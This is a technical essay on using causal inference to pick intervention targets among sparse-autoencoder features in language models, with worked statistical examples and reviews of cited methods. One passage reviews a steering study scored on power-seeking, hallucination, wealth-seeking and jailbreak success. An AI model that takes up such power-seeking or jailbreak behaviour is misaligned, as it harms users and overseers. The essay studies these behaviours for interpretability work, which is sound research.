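Suppose M = 0.8X + e₁ and Y = 0.5M + e₂, where X, e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The joint density is p(x) p(m | x) p(y | m). No factor contains both x and y, so the inverse covariance matrix has a zero for that pair and the dependence graph has no edge between them. But raising X by one unit raises M by 0.8, which raises Y by 0.4. If Y is the behavior, an engineer who considers only Y's neighbors in the graph will test M but not X.

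The opposite mistake can occur when two arrows meet at one variable, as in X→Y←W. Let X and W be independent with variance 1, and let Y = X + W + e, where e is independent noise with variance 1. X and W have zero correlation, but their partial correlation given Y is −0.5, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier correlation screening example. The dependence graph therefore joins X and W, although neither affects the other.

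Suppose that W is the behavior. The best linear prediction of W from the other two is 0.5Y − 0.5X. Lowering X by one would not change W, although an engineer who read the coefficients as causal effects would expect it to raise W by half a unit. Raising Y would not change W either, because Y is an effect of W. *Learning Functional Causal Models with Generative Neural Networks* (Goudet, Kalainathan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which regression weights an effect more heavily than a cause. X feeds into Y with coefficient 0.5, and Y feeds into Z with coefficient 1. The best prediction of Y is 0.25X + 0.5Z, which gives Z twice the weight of X even though Z has no influence on Y.

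### d-separation and Markov equivalence

The rule that connects arrows to independences is d-separation. A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. In the definition used by *Importance Ranking in Complex Networks via Influence-aware Causal Node Embedding* (2025), a set of variables C blocks a path in either of two situations:

- The path contains a chain A→B→D or a fork A←B→D, and the middle variable B is in C.
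- The path contains a collider A→B←D, and neither B nor anything that B affects, directly or indirectly, is in C.

C d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Controlling for M in the chain blocks the only path from X to Y, while controlling for Y in the collider opens a path that was blocked.

Under the Markov condition, variables that are d-separated by C are independent given C, and faithfulness is the converse. Under both assumptions, the causal graph determines the dependence graph. To derive it, one adds a line between every two causes of a shared effect and then drops all the arrowheads, as Dablander and Hinne (2019) explain in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*. A line between F and R can therefore mean that F affects R, that R affects F, or that both affect a third variable, but F is a useful target only if it affects R. A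 missing line means that neither directly affects the other and that they don't both directly affect a third variable. One may still affect the other indirectly, as in the chain.

Different causal graphs can imply the same independences, and such graphs are called Markov equivalent. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (Wang, 2023) states that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. The chain X→M→Y is therefore equivalent to the reversed chain X←M←Y and to the fork X←M→Y. Yet raising X by one unit moves Y by 0.4 in the chain and does not change Y in the other two graphs.

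The collider X→Y←W is the only graph in its equivalence class, since no other graph makes X and W independent but dependent after controlling for Y. But its dependence graph is a triangle, which also fits two other colliders and six fully connected directed graphs, one for each ordering of the three variables. The dependence graph therefore contains less information about causes than the recordings used to build it, in which the zero plain correlation between X and W would distinguish X→Y←W from the other eight graphs.

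### What layer order adds

A network computes its activations in a fixed order, so we know which ones can affect which, unlike with genes or symptoms. If X, M and Y are features of layers 5, 10 and 15 at one token, arrows between them can only point from earlier layers to later ones. Of the three equivalent graphs, this leaves only the chain X → M → Y.

The order helps most with the behavior itself. Suppose the model produces R after computing every recorded activation. Then R cannot affect F, and the two cannot share an effect among the recorded variables, which rules out two of the three explanations for a line between them. If the graph is correct and the Markov condition, sufficiency and faithfulness hold, the neighbors of R are exactly its direct causes among the recorded variables. Generated text needs more care, because each token the model produces becomes input and affects later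 activations.

Between features, an engineer can use the order to build the directed graph itself. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) describes the procedure:

1. List the variables in causal order.
2. For each variable, find a minimal set of earlier variables that makes it independent of all the other earlier ones.
3. Draw an arrow to the variable from each member of that set.

When applied to the collider with X and W listed before Y, the procedure finds that W is independent of X and draws no arrow between them. It then finds that predicting Y requires both X and W. The false line between X and W disappears because the procedure controls only for earlier variables, whereas a dependence graph also controls for later ones. Regressions from one layer to the next, like those in CircuitLasso, avoid the problem in the same way. The procedure also needs little computation by the standards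 of causal discovery. Gao, Ding and Aragam (2020) note in *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning nonparametric causal graphs* that an algorithm given the true order needs only one regression per variable.

If we know the order and assume causal sufficiency, we can replace faithfulness with two other conditions, causal minimality and strict positivity. Causal minimality requires that removing any arrow from the causal graph would break the Markov condition, so every arrow corresponds to some dependence in the data. Strict positivity requires that every combination of values has a nonzero probability or density. According to *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021), positivity guarantees that the minimal set in step 2 is unique. Minimality then guarantees that this set is exactly the variable's direct causes.

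Causal minimality is a weaker assumption than faithfulness because it can hold when effects cancel. Suppose X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through M. Then X and Y are uncorrelated and faithfulness fails, but a regression of Y on both X and M still recovers both arrows into Y.

Positivity is harder to justify. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example where positivity fails and two causal graphs fit the same data. A takes values between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. B is A plus noise of at most 0.3, so A and B always have the same sign. X is about 10 when B is positive and about 0 when B is negative. The sign of A predicts X exactly as well as the sign of B does, so the data fit both A→B→X and B←A→X. Both graphs satisfy causal minimality and are consistent with the order A, B, X. Forcing B from negative to positive raises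 X by 10 under the first graph but has no effect on X under the second.

This situation could easily arise in a network, because SAEs on neighboring layers often have features for the same concept. If two such features are always on or off together, we can't tell from recordings which of them affects a later feature. Positivity is doubtful in any case, because later activations are functions of earlier ones.

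### From arrows to the size of an effect

Once the arrows are known, the effect of an intervention follows from a formula. Under the Markov condition, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, the distribution of that variable given its direct causes. Setting X to x deletes the factor for X and puts x in place of X everywhere else. Summing over all the variables except Y then leaves the adjustment formula:

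P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) P(c)

Here c runs over the combinations of values that X's direct causes can take. If Y is itself a direct cause of X, the formula does not apply and the intervention leaves Y's distribution unchanged. For jointly Gaussian variables, *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) reduces the calculation to a single regression. The effect on Y of raising X by one unit is the coefficient on X in a regression of Y on X and X's direct causes.

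In the chain, X has no causes, so the right regression is Y on X alone, which gives a coefficient of 0.4. Controlling for M as well would reduce the coefficient on X to 0, because X affects Y only through M. The general rule is to control for variables that come before the target, but not for those between the target and the behavior.

The formula also shows where positivity matters. If Z feeds into both X and Y in the earlier eight-token example, finding the effect of setting X to 1 requires the distribution of Y when X = 1 and Z is on, but the recordings contain no such token. The recordings alone could not have supplied the earlier answer, that Y would keep its average of 5. That answer came from knowing that X does not feed into Y.

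A regression of Y on all the other variables measures the direct effect of X, which is how much Y responds to X while everything else stays fixed. The adjustment formula gives the total effect, which also includes the effects X has through other variables. Ablation and steering normally produce total effects, since the later layers respond to the edit. Maathuis and colleagues give two examples of how much direct and total effects can differ. In both, X₂ feeds into X₁ and X₃ with coefficient 0.8, and all three variables have variance 1.

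| Equation for Y (noise omitted) | Direct effects of X₁, X₂, X₃ | Total effects of X₁, X₂, X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Y = −X₁ + 2X₂ − X₃ | −1, 2, −1 | −1, 0.4, −1 |
| Y = X₁ + X₃ | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1.6, 1 |

In the first row, X₂ has the largest regression coefficient and the smallest total effect. In the second row, X₂ has no edge to Y in the dependence graph but is the best target of the three. Nodewise LASSO controls for all the other variables, so its coefficients are shrunken estimates of something like the direct effect. Ranking targets by these coefficients could put the best one last.

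Features of a single layer at the same token cannot affect each other, so the difference between their direct and total effects disappears. If an engineer recorded one layer completely, at every token position and with the SAE error included, all influence on the output would pass through the recorded variables. A regression of R on all of them would give both direct and total effects, provided that the relationship was linear and no feature duplicated others. This is the most favorable setting for the argument. Still, the linear regressions of Guo and colleagues usually failed to predict even the sign of an ablation's effect, so engineers should test such coefficients before relying on them.

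Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) point out in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that the causal order alone is enough to estimate an intervention's effect. An engineer who doesn't know which earlier variables are the direct causes of X can control for all of them. A graph is therefore not strictly necessary in a network whose layer order is known, but it reduces the number of controls, perhaps from tens of thousands to a few. With limited data, that reduction can make a usable estimate possible.

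### Arrow directions that follow variances

Some methods learn the directions from the data instead. Reisach and colleagues found that two popular ones, NOTEARS and GOLEM, owed much of their success to an accident of how researchers test them. NOTEARS looks for the directed graph without cycles that predicts the data with the smallest squared error. Suppose A has variance 1, and B is A plus independent noise of variance 1. The graph A→B has a total error of 2, from the variance of A (1) plus the variance left in B once A is known (1). The graph B→A has an error of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the method correctly chooses A→B. If every value of A is multiplied by 10, as a change of units would do, the errors become 101 and 52. The method then chooses B→A, because with two variables it draws the arrow from the lower variance to the higher.

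In simulated data, a variable usually has higher variance than its causes, since it inherits their variance and adds noise of its own. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of directed paths that run from a lower variance to a higher one, and in their linear simulations it averaged above 0.94. Their deliberately crude baseline, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on the ones before it, matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled all variables to variance 1, neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class. In a real dataset on protein signaling, the share of paths with increasing variance was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

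The scale of an SAE feature is largely conventional. Doubling its decoder direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but divides the feature's variance by four. If an arrow reverses after such a change, its direction can't be a fact about the network. Anyone who learns a directed graph over features, as Meherab and colleagues did, should check whether the arrows stay the same after rescaling and whether they are consistent with the order of the layers. Reisach and colleagues do not expect methods based on scale-free independence tests, such as the PC algorithm, to have the same sensitivity to scale.

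### Bounding the effect over all equivalent graphs

Where no order is available, an honest method has to admit that several graphs fit. Maathuis and colleagues designed one, called IDA, to find genes worth knocking out in bacteria that make vitamin B₂. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the equivalence class with the PC algorithm, which finds the pairs that no set of other variables makes independent, identifies the colliders, and then orients whatever other arrows those force.
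2. For a candidate X, list every set of direct causes that X has in some graph of the class.
3. For each set, regress Y on X and the set, and record the coefficient on X. If Y is in the set, record zero.

The result is a list of possible effects, and the smallest absolute value on it is a lower bound on the size of the real effect. In the chain, X has no causes in one of the equivalent graphs and is caused by M in the other two, so its possible effects on Y are 0.4 and 0. The possible effects of M on Y are 0.5 and 0. The lower bound is 0 for both, so IDA cannot establish that intervening on either variable would change Y. An engineer who knew the layer order would get effects of 0.4 for X and 0.5 for M.

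The guarantees assume Gaussian variables, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Listing every graph in a class becomes impractical at around 15 variables, but listing only the possible causes of each candidate took 2.8 seconds on average for 99 variables. In the bacterial data, which covered 4,088 genes and 71 samples, at least 77% of genes had a single possible effect and none had more than five. When Maathuis and colleagues ranked the genes by IDA and by LASSO regression, only one gene appeared in both top tens.

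The vitamin study had no knockout experiments to show which ranking was better, but a later yeast study did. Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*, took published measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary yeast cultures and in 234 strains that each lacked one gene. They gave IDA only the data from the ordinary cultures and used it to predict how deleting each of the 234 genes would change every other gene, about 1.25 million effects in all. They then checked the predictions against the deletion strains, counting a prediction as a hit if the measured effect was in the top 10%.

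| Method | Hits among its 50 largest predictions |
|---|---|
| IDA | 33 |
| LASSO | 10 |
| Elastic-net (a relative of LASSO) | 8 |
| Random guessing | 5 on average |

IDA also beat random guessing with lists of 250, 1,000 and 5,000 predictions, and when the target was narrowed to the top 5% of effects. Its advantage was smaller and less consistent on simulated gene networks from a public competition. In five networks of ten genes, with ten predictions each, IDA had 4, 4, 5, 1 and 2 hits, while LASSO had 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2.

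The yeast result is good evidence that observational structure can produce a shortlist worth testing. The comparison with LASSO is most instructive for work on activations, because researchers have also used LASSO regressions to build dependence graphs over SAE features. In yeast, LASSO did about twice as well as chance, while IDA, which also takes into account which variables to control for, did more than six times as well as chance. But a third of IDA's 50 most confident predictions were not among the largest tenth of effects, and the test scored only the ranking of effects, not their predicted sizes. The researchers advise following up predictions with intervention experiments whenever possible.

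It is hard to say how well the result would carry over to a neural network. Layer order would remove much of the ambiguity that IDA has to bound. But the biologists measured nearly every gene, and gene expression levels are continuous, whereas a network's variables can be zero on 99.9% of tokens. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extends the approach to several simultaneous interventions, which would suit networks in which one component can substitute for another.

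### Why the best-connected feature is a poor default

An engineer whose graph has no node for the behavior might pick the feature with the most edges, assuming that a highly connected feature must matter. Psychologists have applied the same reasoning to networks of symptoms, hoping that treating the most central symptom would relieve the others. Dablander and Hinne tested this idea by simulation. They generated random causal graphs of 10 to 50 variables, using four kinds of layout and nine densities, and drew 5,000 observations from each. They then estimated the dependence graph with the graphical lasso and compared each variable's centrality in it with its causal influence in the true graph. They ran the simulation 500 times for each combination of settings.

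The study tested five measures of centrality. Degree counts a variable's edges, and strength adds up their weights. Closeness and betweenness depend on the shortest paths through the graph, and eigenvector centrality gives more weight to edges that lead to central variables. The average rank correlation with causal influence was only between 0.3 and 0.5. For all the measures except eigenvector centrality, the correlation fell as the graphs became denser, and in graphs of 30 or more variables it turned negative. In most settings, the most central variable was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the most influential.

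The collider X→Y←W shows why, since Y affects nothing yet has as many lines as each of its two causes. When a variable at the end of a causal graph has many causes, it is joined to all of them, and they are joined to each other. Variables near the end can therefore have many lines but little or no influence, and this mismatch grows as the graph gets denser. Eigenvector centrality did track influence well in the main simulations, where the causal effects were positive on average. When Dablander and Hinne drew effects that averaged zero, its advantage was much less clear. Features can suppress as well as promote each other, so the simulations with zero-average effects may be closer to a neural network.

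Centrality also ignores what the variables represent. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* criticizes the usual measures for treating all nodes as interchangeable, although suicidality and insomnia are very different symptoms of depression. SAE features differ at least as much. The most stable edges in the Gemma 2 27B graph mostly connect basic grammar features, so ablating its best-connected feature would probably interfere with the model's grammar, whatever behavior the engineer wanted to change.

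## Common causes missing from the graph (causal sufficiency)

Suppose that a feature A and a behavior Y both respond to something that nobody recorded. Call it U, and let

A = U + e₁

Y = U + e₂

where U, e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A and Y each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5, and so is the slope in a regression of Y on A. An engineer who read the slope as an effect would expect Y to fall by half a unit for every unit taken off A. But A does not appear in the equation for Y, so ablating it does nothing to Y.

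Controlling for U would bring the partial correlation of A and Y to zero. In practice the engineer is more likely to have a noisy proxy for U, such as another feature B = U + e₃, where e₃ also has variance 1. Every pair among A, B and Y then has a correlation of 0.5, and the partial correlation of A and Y given B is

(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 1/3

The dependence graph is a triangle, although none of its three variables affects another. Adding proxies reduces the partial correlation between A and Y only slowly. With k proxies it is 1/(k + 2), so reaching 0.01 takes 98 of them. More recordings don't reduce it, and layer order doesn't help either, because it rules out an effect of Y on A but not a hidden cause of both.

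A hidden cause can also reverse the sign of an estimate. If Y = 0.5A − 2U + e₂, raising A by one unit raises Y by 0.5, but the slope from regressing Y on A is −0.5. An engineer who relied on that slope to reduce Y would steer A upward, which would increase Y.

### Full access does not make a graph sufficient

Causal sufficiency rules such cases out by requiring that every common cause of two variables in the graph is also in the graph. This assumption can fail even though an engineer can record every activation in a neural network, because a graph over selected features omits most of what could be recorded.

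*Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane, 2026) proves for linear models that a detailed model can be causally sufficient while a model over a few variables built from it is not. The paper's test lists, for each chosen variable, the unchosen variables that can reach it without passing through another chosen variable. If no cancellations occur, the chosen variables are causally sufficient exactly when these lists do not overlap. In the opening example, U is on the lists of both A and Y, so A and Y alone are not sufficient, but A, Y and U together are. The noise term e₁ can be left out because it reaches only A. An engineer therefore doesn't have to record everything. In one of the paper's examples, two variables share three upstream causes, and adding a single new variable that combines two of those causes is enough.

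Causal sufficiency is harder to achieve in networks because they are so densely connected. Every coordinate of the residual-stream vector from which the SAE computes a feature F can also affect a later behavior R through the rest of the stream, so the graph would have to include the whole vector. Those coordinates have common causes in the previous layer, which the graph would also have to include, and so on back to the prompt. The theorem also assumes that each variable has some independent noise, but in a deterministic network the prompt fixes every activation.

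A graph passes the test if each variable is the complete state of a layer at all token positions. The prompt then reaches layer 10 only through layer 5, and reaches the output only through layer 10. But this graph is a chain of whole layers, so we can't use it to choose a target smaller than a layer.

### What activation graphs leave out

The most important missing cause is the prompt, since all the variation in the recordings comes from it. A French web page activates features for French articles, accented letters and Paris, and these features will be correlated across a mixed corpus whether or not any of them affects another. Recording the language and topic of each text is easy and removes part of the problem, but these labels are noisy proxies, like B. Adding every token to the graph would still leave it incomplete, because the words of a text share a common cause outside the network,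 which is what the writer meant to say.

Graphs also leave out layers and token positions. A graph over the block outputs of layers 5 and 10 omits anything layer 3 wrote to the residual stream that both later layers read. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* found that many features pass from one layer to the next nearly unchanged and that others are close to Boolean combinations of earlier ones. Two features that build on the same earlier feature will be correlated, and a graph without the earlier feature can't show why. Omitted token positions cause a similar problem. The subject of a sentence, several words back, can influence the current position through attention in layer 4 and again in layer 9.

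The SAE's reconstruction error is easier to overlook. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs on two small Pythia models, and their features recovered 93–99% of the variance in the activations. The other 1–7% has no node in a feature graph but still passes to later layers, and even a small share of the variance can have a large influence. Yin and colleagues cite this error and the residual stream as reasons that sufficiency holds only approximately for CircuitLasso. The error is easy to compute from the recordings, so an engineer could add its main directions to the graph as controls.

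Screening leaves some recorded variables out of the graph. A single strong common cause will usually survive it. In the opening example, U has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and Y, higher than the correlation between A and Y. But if 50 independent features contribute equally to U, each has a correlation of only 0.1 with A, while A and Y still have a correlation of 0.5. With 200 samples, as in *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a correlation of 0.1 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. Screening would probably discard nearly all 50 causes and keep Y as a candidate neighbor of A.

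### Features from a single layer

The hardest case for causal sufficiency is a graph over features from one layer at one token position, such as the Gemma 2 27B graph. These features can't affect each other, and all share a common cause, the residual-stream vector h. If h were in the graph, every edge between features would disappear, because h determines all their values. Without h, each edge has one of three origins.

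Shared upstream computation is the most interesting of these common causes. Earlier layers may write two concepts into the residual stream together because they occur together in text or because one computation produces both. The resulting edge contains information about the model, but it doesn't imply that ablating one feature will affect the other.

Overlapping encoder directions can also produce an edge. Before applying its threshold, the SAE gives each feature a score, w·h + b, where w is the feature's encoder direction and h is the activation vector. If the coordinates of h were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the correlation between two scores would equal the cosine similarity of their encoder directions. That correlation would be the same whatever the network computes, but it could differ for another SAE trained on the same activations. The duplicate features in the Gemma 2 27B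 graph may be extreme cases of this overlap.

The third origin is competition for a fixed number of active slots. The TopK SAEs in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* keep 32 of their 6,144 or 8,192 features active at each token. If the states of all but two features are fixed and 31 of those are on, the last slot goes to one of the remaining two, so either is on exactly when the other is off. The true dependence graph over on/off states therefore joins every pair that can compete for the last slot, possibly every pair of features, in which case it would be correct but useless. A LASSO would miss most of these edges, because the average correlation between 6,144 equally frequent features would be −1/6,143.

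Support-based screening, the variant in *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, changes which candidates reach the regression, but it can't create effects between features of the same layer. The directed graph that Meherab and colleagues learned also covers a single layer, so its arrows can't represent effects of one feature on another either.

The prompt is a missing common cause of a layer's feature F and a later behavior R, so causal sufficiency still fails when the graph includes edges from features to behavior. But the prompt can reach R only through that layer, so if the engineer regresses R on a complete record of the layer, as in the favorable case described earlier, the regression already controls for the prompt.

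### Recording the full earlier state

One remedy is to record everything that could be a common cause and control for it. This works in the opening example, where a regression of Y on A and U gives A a coefficient of zero. The regression can separate A from U because e₁ lets A vary while U stays fixed.

In a deterministic network, e₁ must come from the earlier state. A record of that state complete enough to guarantee that it includes U also includes e₁, so it fully determines A. No two recordings then have the same earlier state but different values of A, so positivity fails. A regression may still return a coefficient if A is a nonlinear function of the earlier state, but that coefficient depends on assuming that Y is linear in every regressor.

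With partial records, reducing one problem can worsen the other. If the noise in the proxy B has variance v instead of 1, the partial correlation of A and Y is v/(1 + 2v), which falls from 0.33 to 0.08 as v falls from 1 to 0.1. But if the controls also capture 99% of the variance of e₁, the standard error of A's coefficient grows tenfold, and the engineer needs a hundred times as much data for the same precision. The best controls are variables that affect both A and Y, while variables that affect only A are better left out. To tell them apart, the engineer needs to know some of the structure that the graph was meant to provide.

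### Graphs that mark possible hidden causes

Some algorithms allow for hidden causes and show where one might be. The best known is FCI (Fast Causal Inference), which tests conditional independences much as the PC algorithm does and outputs a partial ancestral graph. As *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains, each end of an edge in this graph has one of three marks. An arrowhead at A means that A does not cause the variable at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the independences in the data don't determine whether it does. An edge with arrowheads at both ends indicates a hidden common cause.

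With only A and Y recorded, FCI would put circles at both ends. Layer order turns the circle at Y into an arrowhead, but the question that matters to the engineer, whether A affects Y, stays open. Recording an earlier variable W that is correlated with A can settle it, if faithfulness holds:

- If W is independent of Y, then A does not affect Y. Otherwise W's connection with A would carry over to Y.
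- If W is correlated with Y but independent of it given A, then A does affect Y, and the two have no hidden common cause.

In the opening example, e₁ could serve as W. It has a correlation of 0.71 with A and none with Y, so the engineer could reject A as a target without ablating it. In a language model, it is hard to find a W that varies independently of the hidden causes, because both depend on the same text. It is also hard to test for exact independence when the activations are nearly all zeros.

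Many popular methods do not allow for hidden causes. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve causal discovery algorithms, including PC, NOTEARS and GOLEM, and lists none as supporting hidden causes. In its simulations, differentiable methods such as NOTEARS were fairly robust to commonly studied violations of their assumptions, except changes of scale. But the simulated graphs had at most 50 variables, and a network in which one prompt affects every variable is probably a harder case.

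Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, applied a causal discovery algorithm of this type to attention. An attention block gives each token a set of weights over the tokens it reads, which together form a matrix M. Rohekar and colleagues take M from the last attention layer for one input and use MMᵀ as the covariance matrix of the tokens. The algorithm then uses partial correlations to build a partial ancestral graph for that input. Suppose that token 1 attends only to itself, and each of tokens 2 and 3 splits its attention equally between itself and token 1. Tokens 2 and 3 then have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.71 with token 1. Their partial correlation given token 1 is zero, so the graph has no edge between them.

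The theory requires the Markov condition, faithfulness and a separate causal graph behind each input. It also assumes that attention value vectors are uncorrelated between tokens, which is doubtful in the last layer because earlier attention blocks have mixed information from different tokens.

They used the graphs to find small sets of words in a film review that change a classifier's prediction when masked. For reviews of 60 tokens, the sets averaged 3.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that use attention weights directly. Masking is an intervention, so this is evidence that the graphs help choose which words to test. But the graphs' nodes are input tokens, so they don't provide targets among a model's activations. The hidden causes are also outside the model: they are influences on whoever produced the input, such as a user's intent in the study's film recommendation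 task.

### Splitting the inverse covariance matrix

A hidden variable that affects many recorded ones leaves a recognizable pattern in the inverse covariance matrix. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, start from an identity for Gaussian variables:

K = S − L

Here K is the inverse covariance matrix of the recorded variables, and S is what K would be with the hidden variables held fixed. L summarizes the influence of the hidden variables, and its rank is at most the number of hidden variables. For A, B and Y in the opening example, K has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 everywhere else. With U held fixed, S is the identity matrix, so its graph has no edges. Every entry of L is 1/4, so L has rank one, which matches the single hidden variable U.

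The engineer sees only K and has to recover S and L from it. The method chooses the pair that maximizes the Gaussian likelihood minus a penalty on the absolute values of the entries of S, which favors few edges, and a penalty on the trace of L, which favors few hidden variables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried it on 216 months of stock returns for 84 companies. An ordinary sparse graph had 646 edges. Adding five hidden variables reduced this to 135, and the model fitted the data more closely with fewer parameters. The strongest remaining edges included AT&T–Verizon and Merrill Lynch–Morgan Stanley. These results are consistent with market-wide movements having caused most of the original edges, although no experiment was available to check this.

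The split is not always unique. A published *Discussion* (2012) of the method notes that a matrix can be both sparse and low-rank. If U affects only two of a thousand features, its contribution to L is a single small block, which can't be distinguished from a direct dependence between them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore assume that each hidden variable influences many recorded ones and that S has few nonzero entries per row.

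This condition is a problem for choosing targets because the correction suits broad hidden causes, such as language, topic or formatting, and is least reliable for the narrow ones that create the strongest false edges. When a hidden cause affects 100 features equally, the partial correlation between any two of them falls to 0.01 because the other 98 act as proxies for the cause. When it affects only two features, no others can act as proxies, so the false edge between the two keeps its full strength.

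The method also needs far more data. Its proof assumes at least two samples per variable, or about 262,000 for an SAE with 131,072 features, compared with the 200 used for the Gemma 2 27B graph. Recording that many tokens is easy, but the method must then fit matrices with 17 billion entries.

*Robust causal structure learning with some hidden variables* (2017) uses the split as a first stage, removing the estimated influence of the hidden variables and then searching for a causal equivalence class as if none remained. It also extends the theory to some non-Gaussian distributions. According to *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026), the low-rank part also absorbs spurious correlations from small samples, so the split can be more robust than the graphical lasso even when its assumptions are not exactly right. The split seems worth trying to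 improve a shortlist, but in a single-layer graph the hidden cause is the vector h, so a perfect correction would leave no edges.

Another approach restricts where hidden causes can occur. For linear Gaussian models, *Identifying and estimating sparsest representations of linear Gaussian causal models* (2026) shows that the graph with the fewest edges is generally in the right class, provided that no pair of variables has both a direct effect and a hidden common cause. Without this condition, there can be too many unknowns to estimate. With two variables, for example, the covariance matrix has only three distinct entries, but a model with a direct effect, a hidden common cause and two noise variances has four unknowns. Pairs that violate the condition are probably common in a residual stream, where later features depend on both earlier features and whatever produced them.

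### Front-door steering

Judea Pearl's front-door criterion can identify an effect despite a hidden common cause. In the standard example, an unrecorded trait affects both smoking and cancer, but smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs. If the trait doesn't affect tar directly, we can calculate the effect of smoking on cancer by combining estimates of smoking's effect on tar and tar's effect on cancer, which the trait does not distort.

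Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, use this criterion to justify a steering method called CAS-BiPO. Their causal graph is a chain from the prompt X to the activations H of one layer and then to the output Y. They list three conditions for identifying the effect of steering H:

- H and Y have no unmeasured common cause.
- X blocks every indirect path between H and Y.
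- Every relevant value of H has positive probability given X (positivity).

Freezing the later layers' parameters does not guarantee the condition on common causes, though Doan and colleagues write that it holds "by construction" for that reason. The condition would hold if H were the complete state of the layer, because the prompt could then affect the output only through H. But they define H as the vector at a single token position, and later attention blocks also use the other positions. CAS-BiPO also steers only some coordinates of that vector. The prompt affects the remaining coordinates too, and they can affect Y, so a selected subset has the usual problem of missing common causes. Doan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the selected coordinates carry all of the behavior.

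Positivity fails, although the paper argues that it holds because the early layers are a deterministic, smooth function. A deterministic function gives H exactly one possible value for each prompt, so the steered value has probability zero given that prompt.

CAS-BiPO can still work despite this because it doesn't rely on observational data. It learns a direction and a mask that selects coordinates. At each training step, it intervenes by adding the masked direction to the activations, then runs the later layers and measures how the probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred response change. Its results therefore show what optimized steering can do, but they don't show that observational structure identified the right coordinates.

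The tests covered four behaviors in two models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B. A language model scored three of the behaviors from 1 to 4. The table compares dense steering, which edits all coordinates, with CAS-BiPO at the strongest positive setting.

| Behavior | Dense steering | CAS-BiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (score) | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| Hallucination (score) | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
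| Wealth-seeking (score) | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 0% | 1.7–2.3% |

Sparse steering was thus nearly as strong, and it suppressed wealth-seeking better, with scores of 1.12–1.14 against 1.40. Doan and colleagues describe the masks as using 10–30% of the coordinates, but the share appears larger in their measurements. In one power-seeking experiment, masks with sparsity targets of 70%, 80% and 90% all ended up 66–68% sparse, so they still used about a third of the coordinates. For hallucination and jailbreaking, sparsity was only 55–57%. The scores may therefore be similar across targets because the masks were similar in size.

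They also report that a mask covering 26.7% of the coordinates in layer 15 captured 94.3% of the change that steering caused in layer 16. This is weak evidence that those coordinates control the behavior, because the residual stream carries any edit forward. A change to certain coordinates in layer 15 should therefore show up in the same coordinates in layer 16.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

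Sensitivity analysis leaves the hidden cause out and calculates how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Suppose that A has no effect on Y and that a single hidden variable U accounts for their correlation. In a linear model,

r(AY) = r(AU) × r(UY)

To produce a correlation of 0.5 between A and Y, U must then have correlations with A and Y that multiply to 0.5, such as 0.71 with each. For a correlation of 0.1, 0.32 with each is enough. The engineer can compare these figures with the correlations for the strongest common causes in the recordings. If language, topic and the features of earlier layers never reach 0.71 with both variables, a single hidden cause of that strength is less plausible, although many weak ones together could still produce the correlation.

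The calculation is most useful when the engineer has a specific omitted variable in mind, such as the SAE error. If the SAE error can explain at most 7% of the variance of A, its correlation with A is at most 0.26, so it can't by itself account for a correlation of 0.5 between A and Y, even if it determines Y completely. The prompt has no such limit, because it determines both A and Y and could account for any correlation between them.

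In medicine or economics, researchers often have to stop at such a bound because they can't manipulate the variable. With a neural network, an engineer can add random noise to A and check whether Y changes with it. The noise is independent of the prompt and of every other hidden cause, so if Y changes systematically with the noise, the edit caused the change. This takes extra runs of the model, but it requires no assumption about which common causes are missing.

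## Real effects that leave no dependence (faithfulness)

A feature can affect a behavior and still look independent of it in the recordings. This is the opposite of the error caused by a hidden common cause, which produces dependence without an effect. The faithfulness assumption rules it out by requiring every independence in the data to follow from the causal graph by d-separation. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) point out in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* that nobody can test this assumption from recordings alone without knowing the graph.

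Interpretability researchers also use "faithfulness" for a measurable property of a proposed explanation. A subnetwork has circuit faithfulness if it reproduces the full model's behavior when everything outside it is ablated. Faithfulness in the causal sense is a property of the data and the causal graph behind them.

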